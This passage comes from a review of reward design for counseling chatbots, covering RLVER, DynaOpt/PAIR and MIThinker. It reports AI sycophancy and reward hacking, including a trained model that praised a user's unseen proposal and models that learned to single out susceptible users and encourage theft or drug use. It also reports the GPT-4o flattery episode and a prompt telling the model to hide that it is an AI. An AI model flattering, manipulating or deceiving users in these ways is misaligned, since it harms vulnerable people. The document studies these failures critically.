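Sustain talk predicts worse outcomes more consistently than change talk predicts better ones, so a developer might penalize replies that provoke it. Magill and colleagues explicitly advise against avoiding sustain talk, because exploring ambivalence is part of the method and naturally produces some. A policy could avoid this penalty by keeping clients off the subject, just as it could to earn a high score on Softening Sustain Talk.

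The evidence is weaker still for chatbot training, because the client is usually simulated. Researchers estimated the link between client talk and later behavior from real clients' drinking after their sessions. A simulated client has no later behavior, so there is no evidence linking its change talk to outcomes, however well the counselor's responses predict that talk.

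## Training on the user's mood: the reward that fidelity codes are meant to replace

The weak link between fidelity codes and client outcomes would matter less if developers could reward the outcome itself. In a chat, the nearest thing to an outcome is how the user feels as the conversation goes on. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), a team at the Chinese company Tencent, used this as the reward for training a chatbot in *RLVER* (Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Emotion Rewards).

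### A simulated user with a mood score

The user in RLVER is a language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, playing a character with a personality, a detailed backstory and a hidden intention, such as wanting praise or advice, that it must not state outright. After every reply from the policy, the simulator answers a fixed list of questions about what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the character now thinks and feels. It then raises or lowers the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by at most 10 points and writes the character's next message in a matching tone. Characters who reach 100 say thank you and leave, and those whose score falls very low break off the conversation.

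The reward for the conversation is the last score divided by the maximum:

r = e / 100

Here e is the emotion score after the final reply. Conversations last no more than about ten turns.

This formula can penalize a reply for raising a painful subject, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a character starts at 40 and the policy writes eight replies that each add 5 points, so the score ends at 80 and the reward is 0.80. If the third reply instead raises something painful and lowers the score by 8, the score ends at 67 and the reward is 0.67. To make up the difference, the five remaining replies would have to add 7.6 points each. If discussing the painful subject helps the person a week later, that benefit cannot affect the reward.

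Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because the simulator derives each change through explicit reasoning steps. This is a weaker sense of "verifiable" than in mathematics, where a program can check an answer, because the score is still a language model's estimate of how an invented person would react. In simulation, then, a mood reward and a process reward can both come from a language model reading a transcript, and they differ in what the developer asks the model to judge.

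### What the training achieved

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with no special preparation for emotional support. Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. They compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that evaluates each reply against a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group of sampled replies. They also trained versions with and without a written reasoning step before each reply. In the table, success means the character reached the top of the scale, and failure means the character ended below 10.

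| Version | Mean final score | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version came close to GPT-4o (79.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4), which led this benchmark in June 2025, and it lost only about a point on a mathematics test. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, although the test characters were new. The same version scored 59.6 against a stricter simulator, which reveals less and responds well only when a reply addresses its hidden intention. The drop alone doesn't prove that the policy had overfit to one simulator, because a harder test would lower any model's score.

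### What the trained model came to prefer

Wang and colleagues also had a language model label the support strategies in each reply during training. Praise became much more common, as did what they call deep empathy, which rose from 0.8 to 6.53 on their frequency measure in the best version. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every version, and analysis of the user's problem also stayed rare. They interpret this as a move from shallow problem-solving to genuine empathy.

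They checked for one kind of reward hacking, writing longer replies. The best version started out more concise than its counterpart without reasoning, and its replies grew longer only after its scores had risen, so padding doesn't explain the gain. That check doesn't test for flattery or agreement, and the label "deep empathy" covers some of both. It includes agreeing with the user's view through self-disclosure, and telling a story from the supporter's own life. In one example from the labeling instructions, the supporter recalls crying under a quilt in the last year of high school, which a chatbot would have to make up.

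The main protection against flattery is that the characters have different hidden intentions. Of the 500 training characters, 66 wanted to hear that they were not at fault and 57 wanted sincere praise for what they had done. For these 123, agreement or praise is the right answer by design. But 66 others wanted help reflecting on their own part in the events, and another 66 wanted a critical analysis of what had gone wrong, so a policy that flattered everyone should do badly with these 132.

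The protection is imperfect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the default simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses what the character came for. In their tests, its mood rose after 52.4% of the support strategies, against 33.1% for the stricter simulator. The policy also seldom offered advice, a critical analysis or an explanation of other people's behavior, although 184 training characters wanted one of these. It may have advised only where advice was welcome, or it may have learned that warmth earned nearly as much reward from every character.

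A sample conversation shows the risk. A user says that his boss cut off his proposal in a meeting and told him it lacked depth. He secretly wants praise. The trained model replies that he showed guts, stayed true to his professional judgment and displayed leadership. Its replies include no questions about what the proposal was, so it has no basis for judging whether the boss was right.

Wang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training with the stricter simulator. The version with reasoning then scored 66.4 on the standard test, and the version without it only 19.8. Models trained on the stricter simulator did worse than those trained on the easygoing one even when tested with the stricter one (44.7 against 59.6 with reasoning). Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If they are right, the simulator that is harder to flatter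 is also worse for training, at least for a model this small.

### When a few users can be led

An earlier experiment studied the same pressure when some users give high marks to harmful replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. A language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective. The researchers used the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

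In the therapy-talk setting, the user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft. The chatbot, which also sees notes on the user's background, writes one reply. The starting model had been safety-trained and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged the habits and left out their consequences. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to replace the stock exactly, so that nobody would notice.

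Williams and colleagues had built these users to reward permission, but they consider it unrealistic that everyone in a therapy-like conversation would do so. They therefore ran versions in which only some users were "gameable", meaning they could rate a harmful reply highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to pick them out and encourage them, while treating the other 98% appropriately. In a version with 10%, the researchers gave the trained model the same message from a man three days off methamphetamine, changing only his listed character traits. When the traits described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model recommended a small hit to get through the work week. When they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it challenged the idea of taking a hit and suggested exercise or meditation.

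The notes for gameable users described them as gullible or overdependent, which might have made the task too easy. Williams and colleagues replaced these traits with an arbitrary one, a favorite color, and the policy learned to target users even faster. They also removed every difference from the opening messages, so the policy could tell users apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

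RLVER trains a closely related ability, inferring what each character secretly wants. Wang and colleagues reasonably count this as insight, and counselors need it too. Under a mood reward, though, the policy uses it to work out which characters want advice and which want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

The harm is also hard to find when the model targets only some users. Published tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but a chatbot that handled failed ticket bookings stopped lying about the failures and began talking users out of the trip. Process rewards also rely on automatic judges, so they would have the same problem if a judge missed subtle steering.

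The experiment cannot show how many real people would rate a chatbot this way, because the researchers built the susceptibility into the simulation. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behavior, so it was not limited to one small model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users involves a general assistant, ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. By April 27 it had concluded that the model's behavior was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

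The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' stored memories sometimes made the effect worse. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

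The checks before release failed. Automated evaluations of behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Asking users whether they like a new model will not reveal that it has learned to please them.

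This is weaker evidence about emotional support than it may seem. A thumbs-up rates a reply and doesn't directly measure mood, and some of the behavior, such as fueling anger, could win approval while leaving a person feeling worse. The company also made several changes at once, and its account gives no figures that would separate their effects.

### Four routes to a high score

Together, the cases show four ways a policy can raise a mood proxy without helping the user. The last column suggests a test for each that would work on any support chatbot, whatever reward it was trained on.

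| Route | Where it appeared | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The GPT-4o update; praise for an unseen proposal in RLVER | Describe a good decision and a poor one, and compare the praise |
| Agreement | Therapy-talk; the GPT-4o update | Have each side of a quarrel tell its version, and see whether both are in the right |
| Avoiding painful subjects | Therapy-talk, where the consequences dropped out; possibly the scarce analysis in RLVER | Mention a risk in passing and see whether the chatbot returns to it |
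| Selecting susceptible users | Therapy-talk with 2% gameable users | Send the same message with different user histories |

### What a mood score can notice

There is also a good case for mood rewards. People turn to a support chatbot because they feel bad, so it is fair to judge it by whether they feel better. A mood reward also applies to conversations that have no target behavior, and the MITI fits those conversations poorly. Wang and colleagues report that the simulator's emotion score correlates strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship.

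A mood score can also show when good technique makes the user feel worse. At the start of RLVER's training, nearly every strategy lowered the simulated user's mood, including those labeled as empathy. A reward that counted empathic statements would still have rewarded the empathic ones. Early in training, each use of advice lowered the score by about 4 points. By the end, the best version's advice was raising the score, though it was still rare. The policy had apparently learned when to give advice, which a count of advice cannot measure. In the ten-line example about the man and the wine, the reply "You can see how this ends if nothing changes" is coded as a complex reflection even if he reads it as a reproach and closes the chat.

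Training on the user's mood may even improve skill. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate five abilities, including depth of empathy, insight into the user's situation and quality of suggestions. Every version trained on the default simulator beat the original model on all five, although the reward included none of these ratings. The judge and the simulator may both be biased toward warm prose, so ratings from clinicians would be more convincing.

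After the withdrawal, OpenAI still planned to use user feedback, but with more weight on long-term satisfaction. This would address replies that please users at first but harm them later. Such a reward is difficult to build. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase harmful behavior beyond what short conversations produced. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

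A low mood score is probably more trustworthy than a high one. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while a thumbs-up can follow either help or flattery. A developer could penalize sharp drops in a mood proxy and ignore rises. That would remove much of the incentive to flatter, but the policy would still lose reward whenever it raised a painful subject.

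## DynaOpt: a reflection classifier as the reward

*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used an early process reward for emotional support, which scored the empathy in a reply's wording. The policy rewrote replies that members of the peer-support platform TalkLife had posted to one another. Its main reward was the rise in a classifier's empathy score, which ran from 0 to 6 and credited warmth, understanding and interest in the person's experience. A policy could raise that score by adding "I understand how you feel" to every reply, so the researchers also rewarded fluency, coherence and a close fit between the reply and the post. Reinforcement learning raised the average gain in empathy from 0.75 to 1.64 points. The replies also became more alike, with distinct word pairs per word falling from 0.42 to 0.38. Graduate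 students in clinical psychology preferred the policy's rewrites to those of other systems, but preferred human experts' rewrites to the policy's 80% to 90% of the time.

DynaOpt, a method from the University of Michigan, kept much of this design but replaced empathy with reflection, a skill that the MITI defines more precisely.

### The PAIR scorer

The reflection reward in DynaOpt comes from *PAIR* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022), a scorer built to give counseling students quick feedback on written practice replies. It takes one client statement and one reply, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reflection.

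The training data contains 2,544 exchanges, built from 318 short client statements about topics such as smoking, weight, diabetes and vaccination. For each statement, writers wrote eight replies to specification.

| Writers | Kind of reply | Replies per statement | Total | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI experts | Complex reflection | 2 | 636 | 31 |
| MI experts | Simple reflection | 1 | 318 | 14 |
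| MI experts | Non-reflection | 2 | 636 | 20 |
| Crowd workers | Non-reflection | 3 | 954 | 26 |

A label in this collection therefore records which kind of reply the researchers asked for. One client is sure she will die of breast cancer because her mother did. The complex reflection says that her mother's death was devastating and that she is worried about dying the same way. The simple reflection says that she believes she will die of it too, and one non-reflection asks whether she is giving up.

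Min and colleagues considered exact quality scores too expensive and noisy to collect, so they trained the scorer to put replies in the right order. For three replies to the same client statement, one of each kind, the loss is:

L = max(0, μ − (s_C − s_S)) + max(0, μ − (s_S − s_N)) + max(0, 2μ − (s_C − s_N))

Here s_C, s_S and s_N are the scores of the complex reflection, the simple reflection and the non-reflection, and μ is the minimum gap the scores of neighboring levels should have. Suppose μ is 0.3 and the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The complex reflection scores only 0.2 higher than the simple one, so the first term is 0.1. The other two gaps are wide enough and add nothing. Training pushes the first two scores apart until their gap reaches 0.3.

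An early version of the scorer gave high scores to any reply in the right style, regardless of the client's statement. Min and colleagues added a second loss that pairs a good reflection with a randomly chosen statement from another client and treats the pair as a non-reflection. With this loss, the correlation between scores and labels rose from 0.51 to 0.74 on a test set that included such mismatches, but fell from 0.87 to 0.72 on replies that did belong to their statements.

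### What the scorer may have learned from advice

The crowd workers supplied 60% of the non-reflections. Min and colleagues expected MI experts to have trouble imitating poor practice, so they asked lay people for advice, because unsolicited advice is a common mistake among trainees. *Evaluating Language Models for Assessing Counselor Reflections*, an extended account of the same work by Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, includes the instructions, which asked workers to think about what they would recommend if a friend came to them with the problem.

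This is a sensible way to collect directive replies, but it leaves the scorer a shortcut. Most advice tells the client what to do, while a reflection usually states what the client feels or thinks, often starting with "You're" or "You believe". A scorer can separate the two by grammar, without checking whether the reflection is true of this client. The mismatched pairs do require it to use the client's words, but a reflection written for a random other client will often concern a different problem, so overlap in topic is probably enough to detect the mismatch. The training data lack fluent reflections that are on the right topic but get the client's meaning wrong.

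The scorer did well on human writing. Thirty students in a graduate MI course wrote about 3,000 replies, which a student instructor labeled. If a score of 0.7 or more counts as a complex reflection and a score below 0.3 as a non-reflection, the scorer matched the instructor on 92% of complex reflections, 85% of simple ones and 68% of non-reflections, of which there were only 79. Scores for single replies could still be badly off. One thoughtful reflection, about a parent who wanted healthier snacks for the children but dreaded their whining, scored 0.21.

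Two papers from the same research group differ somewhat on how easily style alone earns a high score. In the extended account, Min and colleagues put stock openings such as "it sounds like" in front of poor replies, and the score stayed low in 97% of 315 cases. They conclude that the scorer can distinguish reflection-sounding language from genuine reflection. But *VERVE* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the scorer is better at spotting "reflection-sounding" language and often gives high scores to incoherent or factually wrong replies.

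The two findings are compatible because they concern different replies. The stock-phrase test added a reflective opening to a reply that was plainly not a reflection. *VERVE*, a system that rewrites trainees' poor replies as reflections, makes a different kind of error. It masks some of the words, has a language model fill the gaps, and checks the result with the PAIR scorer. If the score has not risen enough, it masks more words and tries again, up to five times. This involves no reinforcement learning, but it does search for text that the scorer rates highly, and some of what it finds is nonsense in the form of a reflection. For a client who wants to set an example for his grandchildren, one rewrite says that he would like to see his family "be in there for your family". Human students rarely write such sentences, so the scorer's accuracy on their replies is weak evidence of its accuracy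 on machine-written ones.

### Training the policy

A year later, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) used this scorer as a training reward in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*. A policy with several rewards needs some rule for combining them, and they mainly wanted to know whether the mix should change during training.

The policy was T5-base, a Google language model with about 220 million parameters, roughly a thirtieth the size of the model in RLVER. It was trained to answer one client statement with one reflection. The researchers combined the PAIR exchanges with 1,184 reflections from online support forums, then used half of the data for training, a tenth for development and the rest for testing.

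1. The model first learns by ordinary supervised training, copying the example replies for five passes through the data. This gives the starting policy.
2. For a client statement, the policy writes ten different replies.
3. Three scores between 0 and 1 rate each reply. Reflection is the PAIR score. Fluency measures how predictable the text is to a general language model. Coherence comes from a classifier that learned to tell real pairs of statement and reply from random pairs.
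4. A weighted average turns the three scores into a single reward, R.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy and returns to step 2, for 1,000 steps in all.

The adjustment in step 5 uses self-critical sequence training, in which the policy's own average serves as the standard of comparison. The quantity to minimize is:

L = (1/k) Σⱼ (R̄ − Rⱼ) · log p(replyⱼ) + β · KL

Here k is 10, Rⱼ is the reward of reply j, R̄ is the mean reward of the ten replies, and p is the policy's probability of producing reply j. The bracket is negative when a reply's reward is above the mean, so making that reply more probable lowers the loss. GRPO uses the same principle but also divides by the spread of the rewards.

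KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. This term discourages the model from drifting into unnatural text that happens to score well, and its weight β is 0.05. The paper prints the term with a minus sign, which is presumably a misprint because it would reward drift, contrary to the term's stated purpose. The formula here uses a plus.

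### Shifting the weights

The weights in step 4 are set by a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain results and gradually favors those that have worked well. DynaOpt's bandit can raise the weight of reflection, fluency or coherence, or do nothing. Every ten training steps, the policy answers statements from the development set, and the bandit rates its most recent choice by the total improvement in the three average scores since the previous check. It then chooses again.

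If it chooses reward i, it updates that reward's weight w:

new wᵢ = wᵢ · exp(γ / (K · pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the bandit's probability of choosing that option, and γ is 0.07. The paper does not define K, but in the standard algorithm K is the number of options, so it is 4 here.

Suppose the three weights start out equal and the bandit picks reflection, which had a probability of 0.25. The exponent is 0.07 / (4 × 0.25) = 0.07, so the weight of reflection grows by a factor of 1.073. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, reflection has 0.349 and the other two have 0.325 each.

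| | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Reward with equal weights | Reward after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.720 | 0.724 |
| Reply B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

With equal weights, the two replies tie and training favors neither. After the update, A scores slightly higher, so a group containing only these two would push the policy toward A, the more reflective and less fluent reply. One update changes the weights only a little, but ten such choices in a row at the same probability would give reflection about half of the total weight.

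The bandit's reward comes entirely from the same three automatic scores. If the reflection score is the easiest to raise, the bandit will tend to move weight toward it, whether the policy is raising it by writing better reflections or by exploiting a weakness in the scorer. Dynamic weighting changes how much each score counts but doesn't correct errors in the scores themselves.

### The automatic scores

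Min and colleagues compared DynaOpt with four alternatives. The first gives the three rewards equal weights throughout. Round trains on each reward in turn. DORB, an older method, uses a bandit to pick one reward at a time. C-DynaOpt is a variant of DynaOpt whose bandit also takes the current weights and scores into account. The table shows averages over five training runs on a scale of 0 to 100, with the standard deviation across runs for reflection.

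| Method | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Edit rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 68.5 | 43.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Round | 65.0 ± 3.6 | 48.0 | 86.7 | 81.8 | 92.1 |
| DORB | 66.4 ± 1.8 | 47.2 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 92.2 |
| Equal weights | 71.5 ± 1.9 | 46.6 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| C-DynaOpt | 72.7 ± 1.3 | 46.8 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 91.8 |
| DynaOpt | 73.8 ± 1.4 | 46.1 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 91.7 |

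Reflection scores fell with the two methods that train on one reward at a time and rose with the three that combine the rewards. DynaOpt's lead over equal weighting is 2.3 points, only a little more than the variation between runs of the same method, and five runs are too few to rule out chance. The PAIR scorer was also trained on most of the PAIR exchanges, so its training data probably included many of the test statements.

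The last two columns were not part of the reward. Edit rate measures how little a reply repeats the client's words, and diversity measures how varied the wording is. Both fell under every form of reinforcement learning. Diversity fell by 0.6 points for DynaOpt and by half a point or less for the other methods, and for some methods the drop was no larger than the variation between runs. Edit rate fell by 4 to 8 points, too much to attribute to chance, so the trained policies were copying more from the client.

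A reply can look relevant by copying the client's words. The coherence classifier and the mismatch loss in PAIR both used random pairings, and a reply that reuses the client's words is unlikely to resemble a random one. The results loosely support this explanation. Among the trained policies, Round had the highest coherence score and copied the most, while the two DynaOpt methods had the lowest coherence and copied the least. However, the differences in coherence are tiny, and Min and colleagues did not test the cause. DynaOpt still copied more than the model it started from. Much larger models trained on other process rewards also restate excessively.

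### Two experts read the replies

Two MI experts rated a sample of 100 replies from a single training run, using guidelines based on the MITI. They rated non-reflections 0, simple reflections 1 and complex reflections 2, and Min and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. The table shows both scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | PAIR classifier | MI experts |
|---|---|---|
| DORB | 64.2 | 25.3 |
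| Equal weights | 69.4 | 28.3 |
| C-DynaOpt | 74.1 | 29.9 |
| DynaOpt | 73.5 | 32.1 |

The two columns use different scales, so the gap between 73.5 and 32.1 does not directly measure how much the classifier overrates the replies. The classifier's average of 73.5 is above 70, in the range that its builders treat as a complex reflection. If the rescaling simply halved the expert ratings, a simple reflection earns 50 from the experts and a non-reflection 0. DynaOpt's expert average of 32.1 is then below the score for a simple reflection, and at least 36% of its expert ratings must have been zeros.

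The order of the methods is more reassuring, since DORB ranks last, equal weights third, and the two DynaOpt methods highest on both the expert and classifier scores. DynaOpt scored higher than equal weights by 4.1 points on the classifier and 3.8 points with the experts. C-DynaOpt has the highest classifier score, but the experts rated it below DynaOpt and only 1.6 points above equal weights.

These differences in expert ratings are all too small to settle much. If ratings varied from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible for a three-level scale, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 5 points even with 100 ratings per method. Min and colleagues also give no figure for how well the two experts agreed. On coherence, the experts gave all four methods between 62 and 64, while the automatic classifier gave them about 86.

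### Correct form, wrong content

In one client statement in the paper, a teenager says the whole family needs therapy but the parents refuse to do anything about it. The teenager is tired of it and wants to know whether there is a way out alone. Min and colleagues print each policy's reply to this statement.

| Method | What the reply tells the teenager | Fit with what the teenager wrote |
|---|---|---|
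| Equal weights | The parents are saying that the whole family needs therapy, and it is getting "too overwhelming and overwhelming" | Reverses the parents' position |
| DORB | The parents are fed up with a lack of action on the teenager's side | Swaps who is fed up with whom |
| DynaOpt | The teenager is questioning whether help is available for the entire family | Misses that the question was about getting out alone |
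| C-DynaOpt | The teenager is questioning whether there is any way to get out of the situation | Accurate, but close to the teenager's own closing question |

All four replies have the form of a reflection, since they describe the client's situation without giving advice or asking a question. The first also adds a feeling, as a complex reflection should. Two of them would probably do harm in a real conversation, because they would tell a teenager whose parents refuse to act that the parents are the ones asking for help, or that the parents blame the teenager for doing nothing. The only accurate reply adds almost nothing to the client's statement. A human expert's complex reflection of the same statement names the frustration with the parents and recognizes the wish to deal with the problem alone.

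The paper gives no classifier scores for these replies, so we don't know whether the scorer rewarded the reversals. It probably sometimes did, since *VERVE* mentions high scores for factually wrong replies. The coherence reward would be a weak safeguard, because a reversed reply still mentions parents, family and therapy and looks nothing like a random pairing. The MITI's Empathy rating should catch this kind of error, but DynaOpt's reward has no equivalent.

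### Did the policy game the scorer?

The experiment allows part of the test for gaming set out at the start, which compares the rise in the reward with the rise in ratings from people outside the training loop. Among the four trained policies, classifier scores and expert ratings moved in roughly the same direction, which counts against gross reward hacking. If a policy had found a meaningless phrase with a high PAIR score, its reward would have risen while its expert ratings fell.

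The experts did not rate the starting policy, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the reflections better in their eyes, or only better than those of other trained policies. The classifier had already given the starting policy 68.5, and training with DynaOpt added about 5 points, so the classifier was probably scoring generously before reinforcement learning began. The starting policy was a small model that had learned from human reflections. It already produced their form, and the classifier already gave it credit for that. Copying did increase with training, and this is the clearest side effect in the study. It is not strictly hacking of the PAIR score, since the policies that copied most had the lowest reflection scores.

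Training also put little pressure on the scorer. A model of this size has limited ability to find the scorer's weaknesses, 1,000 steps is a short run, and the KL term keeps the policy near its starting point. Min and colleagues list the model's moderate size as a limitation. They say their aim is to compare ways of combining rewards, and they advise against using the models in clinical settings.

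The experiment gives each client only one reply, so it cannot reveal problems that build up over a conversation. PAIR counts questions as non-reflections, including the human-written reply that asks whether the teenager has talked to the parents. In a longer exchange, this reward would train a policy to reflect at every turn and never ask questions, and the client could not correct a reflection that got the facts backwards. A client who answers "no, they're the ones who refuse" gives the counselor information that a single-turn reward does not take into account.

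Using a larger general model as the scorer did not clearly help at first. In the extended account of PAIR, Min and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 definitions and examples of the three kinds of reply. Its labels correlated with the experts' at 0.53, against 0.72 for the much smaller PAIR model. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and developers now use them as judges both in training and in running chatbots, where a second model can check a draft reply against MI guidelines before the user sees it. Later process rewards also cover more of the counselor's work, including the choice between a reflection and a question at a given point.

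## MIThinker: rewarding the right counseling technique at each turn

Besides reflecting, counselors have to decide when to ask questions, give information or offer options. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model of the same name to make that decision. It writes the thoughts a counselor might have before speaking, including which technique to use. A much larger general-purpose model, which they did not train, then writes the reply with those thoughts in its prompt. Together, the two models form an agent called MindfulMI.

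### Working backward from a counselor's reply

Counselors don't write down what they think between sentences, so the researchers had no thoughts to train on. They reconstructed some from AnnoMI, a collection of MI transcripts in which experts have labeled the technique of each counselor statement. The sessions are staged demonstrations, and 110 of them show good practice. The researchers applied the following procedure to each of the 2,322 counselor replies in those sessions.

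1. A strong language model reads the conversation so far, the counselor's actual reply and its technique label, and writes 20 versions of the thought that could have led to it.
2. GPT-4o writes one reply with the thought in its prompt and one without.
3. A program compares both with the actual reply for similarity of meaning. The thought passes if it brought GPT-4o closer.
4. If the thought fails, a language model criticizes and rewrites it, up to five times.

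This left 31,444 "oracle thoughts", about two-thirds of the possible total. The name reflects the fact that their writer had already seen the answer.

Each thought has six parts. Belief is the client's stage of change, from precontemplation (seeing no problem) to maintenance. Desire is whether the client is using change talk, sustain talk or neither. Intention is what the client is trying to do, such as downplay or resist. Emotion is one word from a list of 11, and trust is one of five levels. The last part is one of eight techniques: open and closed questions, simple and complex reflections, information, advice, options and negotiation.

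MIThinker first learned to imitate these thoughts through supervised training, though the thoughts were imperfect. Experts who checked 60 oracle thoughts found each of the five readings of the client accurate only 71% to 79% of the time.

### Three rewards, added together

GRPO then trained MIThinker on three rewards, each between 0 and 1.

The format reward checks structure:

R_format = 1 if the thought contains all the required parts, otherwise 0

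The alignment reward is meant to capture whether the counselor's behavior is appropriate:

R_align = (technique + belief + desire + intention + emotion + trust) / 6

Each term is 1 if that part of the generated thought agrees with the oracle thought for the same turn, and 0 otherwise. Both thoughts are machine-written, though the oracle thought was derived from what a human counselor said. The formula does not include the reply that the client will read or the client's reaction to it.

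The reasonableness reward comes from a general reward model, trained on human preferences, which has no special knowledge of MI:

R_reason = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Here f is the reward model's raw score for the thought, which the formula maps to a value between 0 and 1. The total reward is the unweighted sum of the three terms, with a maximum of 3.

Choosing the same technique as the human counselor adds at most 1/6 of a point (0.17) out of 3. Raising the raw reasonableness score from 0 to 0.7 adds the same amount. The format reward probably has little effect, because MIThinker, according to Yang and colleagues, already produced the right structure after supervised training, and GRPO responds only to differences in reward within a group.

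### One turn, scored

One of the published cases concerns a smoker whose workplace has just gone smoke-free. The client wants help getting through the working day but doesn't want to quit. When asked why they are so confident they could quit, the client says they see no reason why they couldn't, admits they have never tried, and describes smoking as something they do for fun on breaks, in the morning and after work.

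| Part | MIThinker's thought | Oracle thought | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Precontemplation | Precontemplation | 1 |
| Desire | Sustain talk | Sustain talk | 1 |
| Intention | Justify smoking and avoid pressure | Resist or downplay change | 1, if read generously |
| Emotion | Pessimism | Pessimism | 1 |
| Trust | Guarded | Somewhat guarded | 1 |
| Technique | Closed question | Closed question | 1 |

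The alignment reward is 6/6, or 1, and the format reward is also 1. The paper doesn't report reward scores for this case, so suppose the raw reasonableness score is 1.5, which becomes 0.82. The total is then 2.82, including 0.17 for choosing a closed question.

The labels match, but MIThinker's thought misstates the client's question as one about getting a beer after work. The client had asked for help with the smoke-free hours and mentioned the beer as part of the evening routine. A reply based on this thought could answer a question the client never asked, but the mistake can reduce the reward by at most the 0.17 for intention. The reasonableness reward may not penalize it either, because the formula as written gives the reward model only the thought, without the conversation.

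The two thoughts also give the counselor different next goals. MIThinker's is to build rapport (engaging), while the oracle thought's is to explore the client's motives (evoking). This difference doesn't lower the reward because the formula has no term for it.

### One counselor's choice as the answer

On the same turn, a model prompted to reason step by step chose a complex reflection that acknowledged the client's confidence and enjoyment of smoking. Many MI trainers would accept this reflection, and the MITI gives it more credit than a question. Under the alignment reward, it would score 0.17 lower than the closed question because the counselor in the demonstration happened to ask one. Writing 20 thoughts for each reply doesn't help because they all use the technique given by the label in step 1.

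Much the same team had objected to this kind of comparison a year earlier. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) argued that measuring an agent against a single "ground truth" session can rate a competent counselor poorly because its good replies differ from those in the session. *MIThinker* also acknowledges that a turn can have several good replies and gives this as a reason for adding reinforcement learning, but its technique term still has a single right answer.

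There is still a good argument for a matching reward. Unlike DynaOpt's reward, it gives no credit for a reflection where the human counselor asked a question. It also pulls the policy toward the mix of techniques that good counselors use, so it is harder to exploit than a reward that counts any one technique.

A reply can match the technique and still carry it out badly. "Have you ever gone a day without one?" and "Wouldn't it be smarter to quit while you still can?" are both closed questions, but the second argues with the client. MIThinker would earn the same reward for both, because the reward is fixed before the larger model writes anything. The technique label doesn't determine the wording either. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's replies with those of human counselors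 in AnnoMI. Adding what appears to be the human's own technique label to the prompt raised the word overlap only from 13.6 to 14.3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The reply also depends on instructions that the reward does not affect. MindfulMI's prompt tells the larger model to write as if texting a friend and never to let clients know that it is an AI, because "it will break their heart". Hiding this matters little with simulated clients, but it would deceive real ones.

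### Results with simulated clients

Yang and colleagues tested MindfulMI in 190 conversations with clients played by GPT-4o and compared it with several prompt-based agents. The simplest has a description of MI in its prompt. Another, Chain-of-Strategy, picks a technique before it replies. The strongest is CAMI, the agent from the 2025 paper, which also infers the client's stage of change and searches for a topic that might motivate the client.

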